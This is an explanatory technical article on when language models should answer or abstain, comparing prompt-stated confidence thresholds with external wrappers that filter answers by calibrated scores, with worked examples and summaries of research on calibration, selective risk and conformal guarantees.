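# Telling a language model when to abstain versus thresholding its confidence from outside

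## The decision to answer or abstain, and two ways to control it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer factual questions in much the same assured tone whether the answer is right or invented. Researchers call the confident falsehoods hallucinations. A model can also abstain by returning "I don't know", and for some uses, such as giving a drug dose or a legal citation, abstaining is far better than giving a wrong answer. But a model that abstains on every question is useless, so someone has to decide how confident the model must be to answer, and something has to apply that standard to each question.

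Developers can control whether a language model answers or abstains in two ways. Under instructed self-abstention, the prompt states the penalty for errors or the confidence required, and the model decides whether to answer. Under an external threshold, a program outside the model, also called a wrapper, releases the model's answer only if a confidence score exceeds a set value. The choice between them often matters for actual models, though it would not for an ideal one. This difference is of interest beyond engineering because it may bear on whether a language model has credences (degrees of belief) and whether it uses them when it decides what to do.

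### The scoring rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. So answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which is to say when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives t = 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives t = 0.9. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, so a grader who wants to require 99% confidence has to deduct 99 points for each error.

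With no penalty for wrong answers, t is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. This scoring rule is ordinary accuracy, which most tests of language models use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, but with a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. Both are below the always-abstain baseline, the score of a policy that never answers, which is 0 under this rule.

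The same rule turns up in the literature on other scales. A grader can pay for abstention instead of charging for errors: 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining, 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the threshold is visible without any algebra. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), and t/(1 − t) is just L. Shifting and stretching the scores in this way never changes which choice has the higher expected score. A third scale appears in work by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, who award 1 − t for a correct answer and take off t for a wrong one. At t = 0.75 the three look like this:

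| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Both scales lead to the same decisions but give different averages. An average of 0.05 per question on the bottom scale equals 0.20 on the top one, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

Research on when a system should abstain is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem, in which the system assigns a weight to each consequence of its decisions and minimises the expected risk. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting a pattern and worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. The system finds the most probable class for the pattern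 and accepts it only if its probability reaches a threshold, which depends on how heavily errors are weighted relative to rejections. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer patterns. The proof assumes that the system has the true probabilities, and the guarantee can fail with estimated ones. Nobody has the true probabilities for a language model's answers, so telling the model when to abstain and thresholding its confidence from outside must both rely on substitutes.

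### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In a character reader the cost of an error sits in the machinery. A language model takes instructions in plain language, so a developer can simply write the cost down:

> Answer the question below only if you are more than 75% likely to be right. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "I don't know" earns 0 points.
>
> Question: Who was the third president of the United States?

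The model's reply goes straight to the user, so any effect the threshold has must occur inside the model as it produces that reply. Terven and colleagues state only the required probability, leave out the points, and add two worked examples. One asks for the capital of France and shows the answer, and the other asks which integer an unspecified person privately chose yesterday and shows an abstention.

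Much of the interest in telling a model when to abstain comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers tune and select models on such tests, so models keep guessing. They proposed adding a sentence to each question in existing benchmarks, stating the confidence required and the penalty for a mistake. As precedent, they cited India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, which have penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, and told candidates so in the instructions. They credited Wu and colleagues (2025) with earlier "risk-informing" prompts that also stated penalties.

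Kalai and colleagues gave two main arguments for stating the penalty instead of applying it silently. First, the right penalty depends on the application and developers would never agree on one, but a stated threshold allows objective grading even if the number is chosen at random. Second, under a hidden penalty, a model that abstains often scores best at some settings and one that rarely abstains does at others, whereas a single model could be best at every stated threshold by adjusting to each. They called this adjustment behavioral calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

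Anyone who consults the preprint should watch for a slip. It pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, where its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to t = 2/3, so a test that used the printed pair would ask for one standard and score by another. (The sentence that defines behavioral calibration also has the direction reversed, with the model abstaining when its chance of being right is above the target.)

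The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 has the correct pairs and uses the term "open rubric" for a test question that states in its text how errors and abstentions are scored. With a closed rubric, the grader may apply a penalty without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues tried the wording on four frontier models at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, using the version that gives credit for abstaining because they found its incentives simpler to understand. They acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since real users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, and that with suitable scores a closed rubric could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. An open rubric tests only whether the model can meet a standard that somebody else has set.

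### Filtering answers from outside

The external threshold needs a short program:

```
function respond(question, t):
    answer = ask_model(question)          # prompt forbids abstaining
    p = confidence(question, answer)      # a number from 0 to 1
    if p > t:
        return answer
    else:
        return "I don't know"
```

The threshold is used only in the comparison near the end, and the model never receives it. In this arrangement, Terven and colleagues prompt the model to give its best short answer even when uncertain. Experimenters can therefore collect the answers and scores once and then apply any threshold.

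The hard part is the line that computes p. Researchers mostly fill it with one of three signals.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words or option letters of its answer. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write.) It works best for multiple choice. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labeled the options with letters and measured the probability of each letter. Their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, gave probabilities that matched how often the options were correct. Free text is harder because the probability is split among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president."

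P(True) gets around this by turning any answer into a true-or-false question. After the model answers, the program shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that this probability was poorly calibrated and often near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. With twenty examples it became reasonably reliable, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers for comparison helped further on short-answer tasks. They suspected that models find their own answers harder to judge than other people's because a model's own mistakes are ones it finds plausible.

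Verbal confidence is the probability of being right that the model states in words or numbers. It is the only one of these signals available when a provider exposes only text. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to reply with a percentage when asked how confidently it could answer a question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a separate numerical output. Terven and colleagues, reviewing later work, report that verbal confidence is often too high, but that models can be trained to express useful probabilities in words.

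These numbers can differ. The same model can assign a probability of 0.9 to its answer's tokens, assign 0.6 to "true" when shown the answer, and then state that it is 95% sure. "The model's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which number we mean, and this matters for any claim about credences.

### A worked example

Take 100 questions in five groups of 20. A model's chance of being right is 0.95 in the top group, then 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. The penalty is 3, so t = 0.75. If each group comes out exactly as its probability predicts, answering it has this result:

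| Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 1 | +16 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 4 | +4 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 8 | −12 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 12 | −28 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 18 | −52 |

The best policy answers the groups at 0.95 and 0.80 and abstains on the rest. It gets 35 right and 5 wrong and scores 35 − 15 = +20. Answering everything gets 57 right and 43 wrong and scores 57 − 129 = −72, much worse than the 0 from abstaining on everything.

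Three measures describe such a policy. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, here 40%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Utility is the average score per question under the stated rule, here 0.20. The policy that answers everything has a coverage of 100%, a selective risk of 43% and a utility of −0.72.

Coverage and risk alone can mislead. Suppose the policy also answers the group at 0.60. It now has 47 right and 13 wrong, so 78% of its answers are correct, which is above the 75% standard. But its score drops from 20 to 8, because the added group is below the standard. The threshold applies to each question separately, and an average over the released answers can hide the violation when stronger groups raise it.

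The best policy depends on the penalty. At L = 1, the group at 0.60 becomes worth answering and the best score is 34. At L = 9, answering the group at 0.80 loses points (16 right and 4 wrong, for a score of −20), so the model does best by answering only the top group, which scores +10.

So far the example has assumed that the chances are known. A real wrapper has only its score, which can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives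 1.

An overconfident confidence score might read 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 for the five groups. It still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUROC is 0.84, the same as for the true chances. (The AUROC is below 1 because every group mixes right and wrong answers.) But a cut at 0.75 now releases four groups, with 55 right answers and 25 wrong ones, for a total score of −20. Recalibration fixes this by using labelled questions to correct the confidence score. Here it would show that answers with a reading of 0.90 are right only 60% of the time, and the wrapper would return to +20.

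A score of 0.57 for every question would be perfectly calibrated, since 57 of the 100 answers are right. But it would be useless for deciding which answers to release, because its AUROC would be 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75 would withhold every answer. Recalibration couldn't help, because the score doesn't rank the answers. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time, which has a calibration error of zero.

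Interventions can improve calibration while barely changing discrimination. When Kadavath and colleagues added more worked examples to the P(True) prompt, the probabilities moved closer to the observed frequencies of correct answers, but the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers improved much less.

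## What an external threshold can guarantee about the error rate

A developer who adds a wrapper usually wants to promise something like "no more than 25% wrong", which could mean at least three things. Under a per-question standard, every answer released must have at least a 75% chance of being right. Under a cap on selective risk, at most 25% of the answers given may be wrong, whichever questions they came from. Under a cap on wrong answers overall, errors may make up at most 25% of all questions asked, including declined ones, so each abstention adds to the total without adding an error.

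The readings lead to different policies for the 100 questions in the worked example. The policy in each row of this table releases as many whole groups as its target allows.

| Target | Lowest group released | Answers | Wrong | Share of answers wrong | Share of all questions wrong | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% on each question | 0.80 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5% | +20 |
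| Selective risk of at most 25% | 0.60 | 60 | 13 | 21.7% | 13% | +8 |
| At most 25% wrong overall | 0.40 | 80 | 25 | 31.3% | 25% | −20 |

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, capping selective risk at 25% is the same as requiring a total score of at least 0. The cap therefore only ensures that the policy does no worse than always abstaining, whereas the per-question standard picks the best-scoring policy. A 25% cap on wrong answers as a share of all questions allows a negative score, because a system could meet it by answering 25 of the 100 questions and getting all 25 wrong.

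People still ask for a cap on the error rate because penalties for errors and abstentions are hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where nobody can easily assign a penalty to an error or a handover.

A cap on selective risk also limits coverage. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the cap is α, the wrapper must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. In the worked example, μ = 0.43, so a 25% cap means withholding at least 24 of the 100 answers. Even if all 24 were wrong, 19 errors would remain among the other 76, which is exactly 25%. The real wrapper has to withhold more because its score cannot pick out only the wrong answers.

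### Recalibration

The per-question standard needs a probability for each question, which usually means recalibrating a raw score on labelled questions, where someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) lists logistic scaling (Platt scaling) and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods.

Logistic scaling takes the log-odds of the score, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and fits two numbers, a and b, so that az + b, turned back into a probability, predicts as well as possible which labelled answers were right. In the worked example, the overconfident score was 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 for groups whose true chances of being right were 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. With 20 labelled questions in each group, the best fit is about a = 1.03 and b = −1.96. The corrected scores are 0.94, 0.84, 0.58, 0.37 and 0.12, so a cut at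 0.75 now releases only the two groups whose true chances are above 0.75.

Nearly all of that correction comes from the shift, b. Temperature scaling, a popular simplification, leaves b out, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it surprisingly often the most effective method for neural classifiers. But temperature scaling only multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. With a penalty of 1, a wrapper that used it here would keep releasing the group that is right only 40% of the time.

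Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared error against the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the example, it returns the five observed frequencies. If one group were right 60% of the time and an equally large group with the next lower reading were right 70% of the time, it would assign 65% to both. It can follow any rising shape, but needs more data than a two-parameter fit to do so reliably.

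Neither method guarantees an error rate. Even with more data, the per-question standard holds only on average over questions that share a score. A corrected score of 0.60 means that the model got 60% of the questions with that score right, but the group may mix questions it always gets right with questions it never does. The procedures that do come with proofs cap the total error rather than the error on each question.

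### A threshold with a stated probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure caps selective risk, the error rate on the questions a model answers. It takes a trained model, any confidence score, a target risk r, a tolerated chance of failure δ, and m labelled questions. The score need not be a probability, because the procedure uses only the order in which it ranks the questions.

1. Sort the labelled questions by confidence.
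2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the answers it releases, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Find the error rate b at which n answers would contain e or fewer errors with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try. This is the highest error rate that the data leave plausible.
4. If b is below r, lower the threshold to release more answers. If not, raise it.
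5. Repeat about log₂ m times, and report the last threshold with its bound.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the labelled questions, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound. It assumes that the labelled questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same source.

Proving that the error rate is below a cap takes many labelled questions. In the worked example, 13 errors in 60 answers is an error rate of about 22%, but for one threshold fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 32%, so the sample is too small to certify the 25% cap. With 1,000 labelled questions in the same proportions, which give 130 errors in 600 answers, the bound drops to 24.6%. Trying ten thresholds on those 1,000 questions and dividing δ among them raises the bound to about 26%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models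 with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this division by testing thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full δ. The paper applies its method, which also needs only a ranking, to seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. With a target error of 1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is harder, the classifier there answered 49% with a target of 5% and 26% with a target of 2%. The measured error stayed below the bound in every case they report.

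In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object to Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search. Selective risk can rise as the threshold rises, because stricter thresholds also remove right answers, and the search may then miss a threshold that meets the target r. The objection is sound, but it affects whether the search meets the target more than whether the bound holds, because the theorem covers the bound at every step. A search that goes wrong ends with a bound above r, which the developer can see. Geifman and El-Yaniv themselves note that a badly skewed score can leave the bound far from the target.

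### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose to cap the total number of wrong answers. Raising the threshold never increases that number, so they can use conformal risk control, which sets a threshold from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

Their program takes the model's most likely answer and samples ten more with some randomness. It then asks the model how many of the ten agree with the original, and uses the expected count as the score. To set the threshold, it finds the lowest value at which

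(errors released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled questions. The extra 1 treats the next question as an error in advance. With the 100 questions and α = 0.25, releasing four groups gives 26/101, or 25.7%, which just misses. Releasing three gives 14/101, so the wrapper stops there.

An external threshold can guarantee that the expected share of all questions answered wrongly is at most α. This is an average over possible sets of labelled questions as well as over new questions, so an unlucky labelled set can produce a threshold that lets through too many wrong answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability but need stricter thresholds. All these guarantees require the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

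In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, agreement between samples gave a considerably better trade-off than token probability on Temporal Sequences, a set of reasoning problems about people's schedules that often draws long replies. The two were about equal on the short trivia answers of TriviaQA. When labelled data was scarce, picking the threshold that met the target on that data, with no correction, sometimes exceeded the cap.

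Two papers extend the conformal approach to selective risk. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) rewrites the cap as a requirement that the expected number of wrong answers minus α times the expected number of answers be at most 0. For three groups in the worked example, this quantity is 13 − 0.25 × 60 = −2. It can rise as well as fall as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by deriving its bound from how stable the chosen threshold is when the calibration data change slightly.

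### When the questions change

None of these proofs covers questions from a different source, and users rarely keep to the topics a developer has labelled. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mix of SQuAD and questions from another dataset. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions, so no single correction of the 0.6 can be right for both.

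When 80% accuracy was required on the answers given, the model's own probabilities let it answer 48% of the mixed questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier to predict the model's errors from its top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a third dataset that was not in the test. Coverage rose to 56%, where the best possible was 75%. The gain almost vanished when the test questions came all from SQuAD or all from elsewhere, so the model's own probabilities did worse because the two were mixed. These figures measure how well each score ranks the test questions. A fixed threshold carried over to a new source has a further problem, because the same score can correspond to a different accuracy there, as 0.6 did.

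*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting the threshold during use. It drops the assumption that all the questions come from the same source and lets an adversary choose them, with only partial feedback on the system's responses. Strict control of the error rate is then impossible in general. The method makes the total excess over the cap grow more slowly than the number of questions, so the average excess shrinks towards 0. Early users may still see far more errors than the cap allows.

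### What the wrapper needs

Labels are the main expense, and they can be wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a standard word-overlap grader had misjudged 45 of them. They instead used a grader built from the language model itself, which misjudged 4, so the true error rate may be up to five percentage points above the measured one. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes the same point about models that write database queries, whose reported risk depends on the choice of correctness labels.

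Setting a threshold requires no labels if the target is coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A developer can rank questions by confidence score and have the model abstain on the lowest 30%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that such thresholds hit the intended abstention rate on new data to within 1.2 percentage points on average, but they don't guarantee any error rate on the questions answered. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) also avoids labels, by fine-tuning a model to abstain where its own token probabilities are low. On six models, it found no detectable difference from fine-tuning with labels at the same coverage. This method cannot catch errors the model makes confidently, and it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate either.

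Getting the score often takes an extra query, as with P(True), which needs a second call to the model for each answer. Token probability adds no cost. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) puts the cost of verbal confidence at 1.7 times that of the bare answer, four sampled answers at 4 times, and four samples with verbal confidence at 6.8 times.

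Models also use very few numbers when they state their confidence. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative, it gave only eight distinct confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. One threshold withheld 23.6% of the labels and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. A developer who needed 98% had to use the next available threshold, which withheld 39.7%. They propose averaging over the probabilities the model gives to each possible digit, which turns the eight values into hundreds. With this method, 98% accuracy required withholding 28.1% of the labels, but it works only where the provider exposes token probabilities.

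Newer models also tend to report the same few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on knowledge, arithmetic and common-misconception questions, and each model's three most frequent values made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Recalibration would lower that 100 to about 0.79. Since 100 is the highest value the model can report, a wrapper with t = 0.9 would then withhold every answer. Asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 made the reports somewhat more informative for every model.

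### Scoring confidence across all thresholds

A developer who doesn't yet know the penalty may want a score that serves well at any threshold. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages utility over all thresholds from 0 to 1. (This is a different Wu from the one behind the "risk-informing" prompts.) At each threshold t, a wrapper answers if the reported confidence s is at least t, and an error costs the usual t/(1 − t). Adding this up over every t below s gives

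- s for a right answer,
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A right answer at 99% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses about 3.6. At 50% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.19. A wrong answer at 100% would lose infinitely many points, so the confidence has to stay below 100%.

The theorem is that the expected score is highest when the reported confidence, s, equals the true chance of being right, p. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is 0 only at s = p. If a model reports p, an outside program can therefore make the best decision at every threshold, but the theorem doesn't show that any model has p available to report.

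Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions and state their confidence. On SimpleQA every model scored below 0, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, so a wrapper that never answered would have scored higher than all twelve. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76. On the AIME mathematics competition, scores ranged from 0.57 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss to −6.52 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, so it can separate models that look alike on other measures. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers with confidence near 100%.

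Two simple changes greatly improved Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised it from −2.97 to −0.25. Isotonic regression raised it to 0.02 and cut the model's calibration error from 68.1% to 1.5%. That score is still barely above the always-abstain baseline, and the other four models that Wu and colleagues recalibrated also ended within 0.03 of 0. Recalibration stopped the wrapper from releasing bad answers, but the confidence scores still ranked answers too poorly for the wrapper to find many good ones.

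### Why an instruction carries no such guarantee

The proofs require that each answer has a score before it is released or withheld, and that the developer can change the threshold without changing the answers. If the developer instead prompts the model to "answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right", the model returns an answer or an abstention, and no theorem connects the 75% with the share of answers that are right. Raising the number in the prompt is not even guaranteed to reduce errors.

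A developer can still bound the error rate of an instructed model, because the binomial bound in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure applies to any fixed policy, including a prompted one. If the model answers 600 of 1,000 labelled questions and gets 130 wrong, its selective risk is below 24.6% with 95% confidence, as long as later questions come from the same source. But the bound holds only for that prompt and that version of the model. If it is too high, the developer has to change the wording and run the model again, while a developer using a wrapper can try every threshold on the answers and scores already collected. The developer could also run the prompt with ten different stated penalties and keep one that passes the test. The guarantee would be real, but it would come from the labelled questions, and the penalty that passed might be far from the one the application calls for.

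## How to read a gap in performance between the two

When thresholding a model's confidence from outside scores higher than letting the model decide whether to abstain, the obvious inference is that the model has information about its chances of being right and does not act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew this inference in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, after stating penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers in the prompt. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's own decisions earned an average of −0.69, scaled by the size of the penalty, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Applying the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence raised the average to −0.004.

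Even after this apparently large improvement, the wrappers for all ten models scored below 0 on this test, which is worse than never answering. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, while a penalty of 10 justifies answering only at about 91% or above. Answering anyway was a real failure to act on its own stated confidence. But the wrapper gained mainly by withholding most of the answers, which doesn't require knowing which ones are right.

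### Splitting the gap into coverage and selection

Define the gap as the wrapper's utility minus the instructed model's, with the same questions and the same threshold t. Suppose a policy has coverage c and a share a of its answers is right. Per question asked, it earns c × a points and loses c × (1 − a) × L. Since L = t/(1 − t),

utility = c × [a − (1 − a) × t/(1 − t)] = c × (a − t)/(1 − t).

A policy therefore beats always abstaining only if its answers are right more often than t, and coverage multiplies the gain or loss. For the best wrapper in the worked example, the gain is 0.4 × (0.875 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.20. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses the same identity on a scale where abstaining earns t points, so the gain over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy − t). At t = 0.9, any gap is ten times larger on the penalty scale than on Moon's scale.

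Two policies can differ in how many questions they answer and in which questions they answer. Matched coverage separates these differences. The experimenter moves the wrapper's cut-off until it answers as many questions as the model did, and then compares the two sets of answers. This splits the gap into a coverage part and a selection part:

- coverage part = wrapper's utility at its own cut-off − wrapper's utility at the model's coverage
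- selection part = wrapper's utility at the model's coverage − model's utility

Suppose two models are given the 100 questions from the worked example at t = 0.75, where the best wrapper scores +20. Model A answers the 80 questions it is most likely to get right, and Model B answers 40 picked at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80 | 40 |
| Right | 55 | 22.8 |
| Wrong | 25 | 17.2 |
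| Score | −20 | −28.8 |
| Gap | 40 | 48.8 |
| Wrapper's score at the same coverage | −20 | +20 |
| Coverage part of the gap | 40 | 0 |
| Selection part of the gap | 0 | 48.8 |

(Model B's figures are averages over random draws. A single draw would typically land within about 10 points of −28.8.)

The gaps are similar in size but have different causes. Model A ranks its answers perfectly, since the 20 questions it declines are the 20 it is least likely to get right, and a stricter cut-off would recover all 40 points. Model B is right on 57% of the questions it answers, the same rate as for all 100 questions, so its choices of which questions to answer don't help identify the correct answers. Answering more or fewer questions would not fix that.

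Matched coverage doesn't work if a model answers everything or nothing, because it has made no selection to compare. Moon counts a threshold only if the model gave at least 20 answers and 20 abstentions. Coarse confidence scores also make matching difficult. When many answers share one score, a wrapper may have to break ties at random to match the model's coverage.

### Why the wrapper might win

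Model B behaves as if it consults no estimate of its chance of being right when it decides whether to answer. Choosing which questions to answer no better than at random, at matched coverage, is good evidence for this explanation. Choosing well is weaker evidence against it, because decisions and confidence scores can agree just because both follow the question's difficulty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that many studies have checked whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, but few have checked whether models use it to make decisions. Settling whether they do requires changing the confidence inside the model and recording what happens to the decision.

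An easier check is to ask the same question at several stated thresholds t. As t rises, a model that compares a fixed estimate with t may switch from answering to abstaining, but it should never switch back. Moon found decisions that broke this rule on up to 40% of a model's questions. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold could itself change the estimate, so a model could break the rule while still comparing its estimate with t.

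Model A seems to use a good estimate but apply the wrong cut-off. An experimenter can test for this by inferring the cut-off from the model's choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with cases from kidney-disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they collected three probability judgments and 13 yes-or-no decisions, and inferred a number that they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt, they then found the degree of belief at which the model was equally likely to say yes or no. If the model follows its instructions, this equals the threshold stated in the prompt.

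Smolin and Wilder stated each threshold in three equivalent ways: as a required probability, as how bad one kind of error is relative to another, and as a bet. Of the three models whose cut-offs they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds. The weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. But even the weaker models' decisions varied systematically with the inferred belief. Such a model can score lower than external thresholding just because it applies the wrong cut-off.

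Moon tests more directly whether a model uses the threshold, by supplying the probability estimate. The prompt gives the model a candidate answer, the probability that it is correct and the scoring rule, then asks whether to give the answer or abstain. If the model still ignores the threshold, a missing estimate cannot be the reason. The test is less clean for some models, which give their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability and so don't base their decisions only on the number supplied.

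A model could also have a sound estimate and the right cut-off but not treat abstaining as an available reply. This is plausible for models whose developers selected them on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Naming the reply in the prompt while keeping t fixed tests for this. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate of 12 open models at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. A change that large can close most of a gap, but it doesn't show that the models now apply the threshold, since raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 with the line in place barely changed how often they abstained.

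Finally, the wrapper may have an advantage that the model lacks, most importantly labels. The overconfident score from the worked example, cut at 0.75, releases the same 80 answers as Model A. Model A could therefore be applying the correct threshold to inflated estimates, in which case its 40-point gap measures only the benefit of recalibrating on the labelled questions. If so, the gap would vanish when the wrapper used the raw score. Changing t also helps distinguish inflated estimates from a failure to follow the threshold. If Model A applies each stated threshold to those inflated estimates, it answers 60 questions at t = 0.85 and 40 at t = 0.95, whereas a model with accurate estimates and a fixed low cut-off answers 80 at every threshold. Labels cannot explain the gap that Wang and colleagues found, since their wrapper used stated confidence without recalibration.

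The wrapper may also see the finished answer. P(True) scores an answer that already exists, while an instructed model may have to decide whether to answer in its first few words. A fair comparison either uses a score taken before the model answers or lets the model write out its answer before deciding whether to give it. Moon made the first kind of comparison with a version of OLMo 3, an open model, fine-tuned to abstain. At thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75, the model's decisions scored 0.003 to 0.022 points per question lower than those of a wrapper that judged only the question, and 0.033 to 0.068 lower than those of one that judged the finished answer.

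The two arrangements may produce different names or dates for the same question, because the wrapper's prompt forbids abstaining while the instructed model's prompt states a penalty. An experimenter can remove this difference by scoring both policies on one fixed set of answers. Moon compared the models' choices with P(True) using selection regret, which is how many more right answers the model declines than P(True) would at the same coverage. The result changed considerably with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

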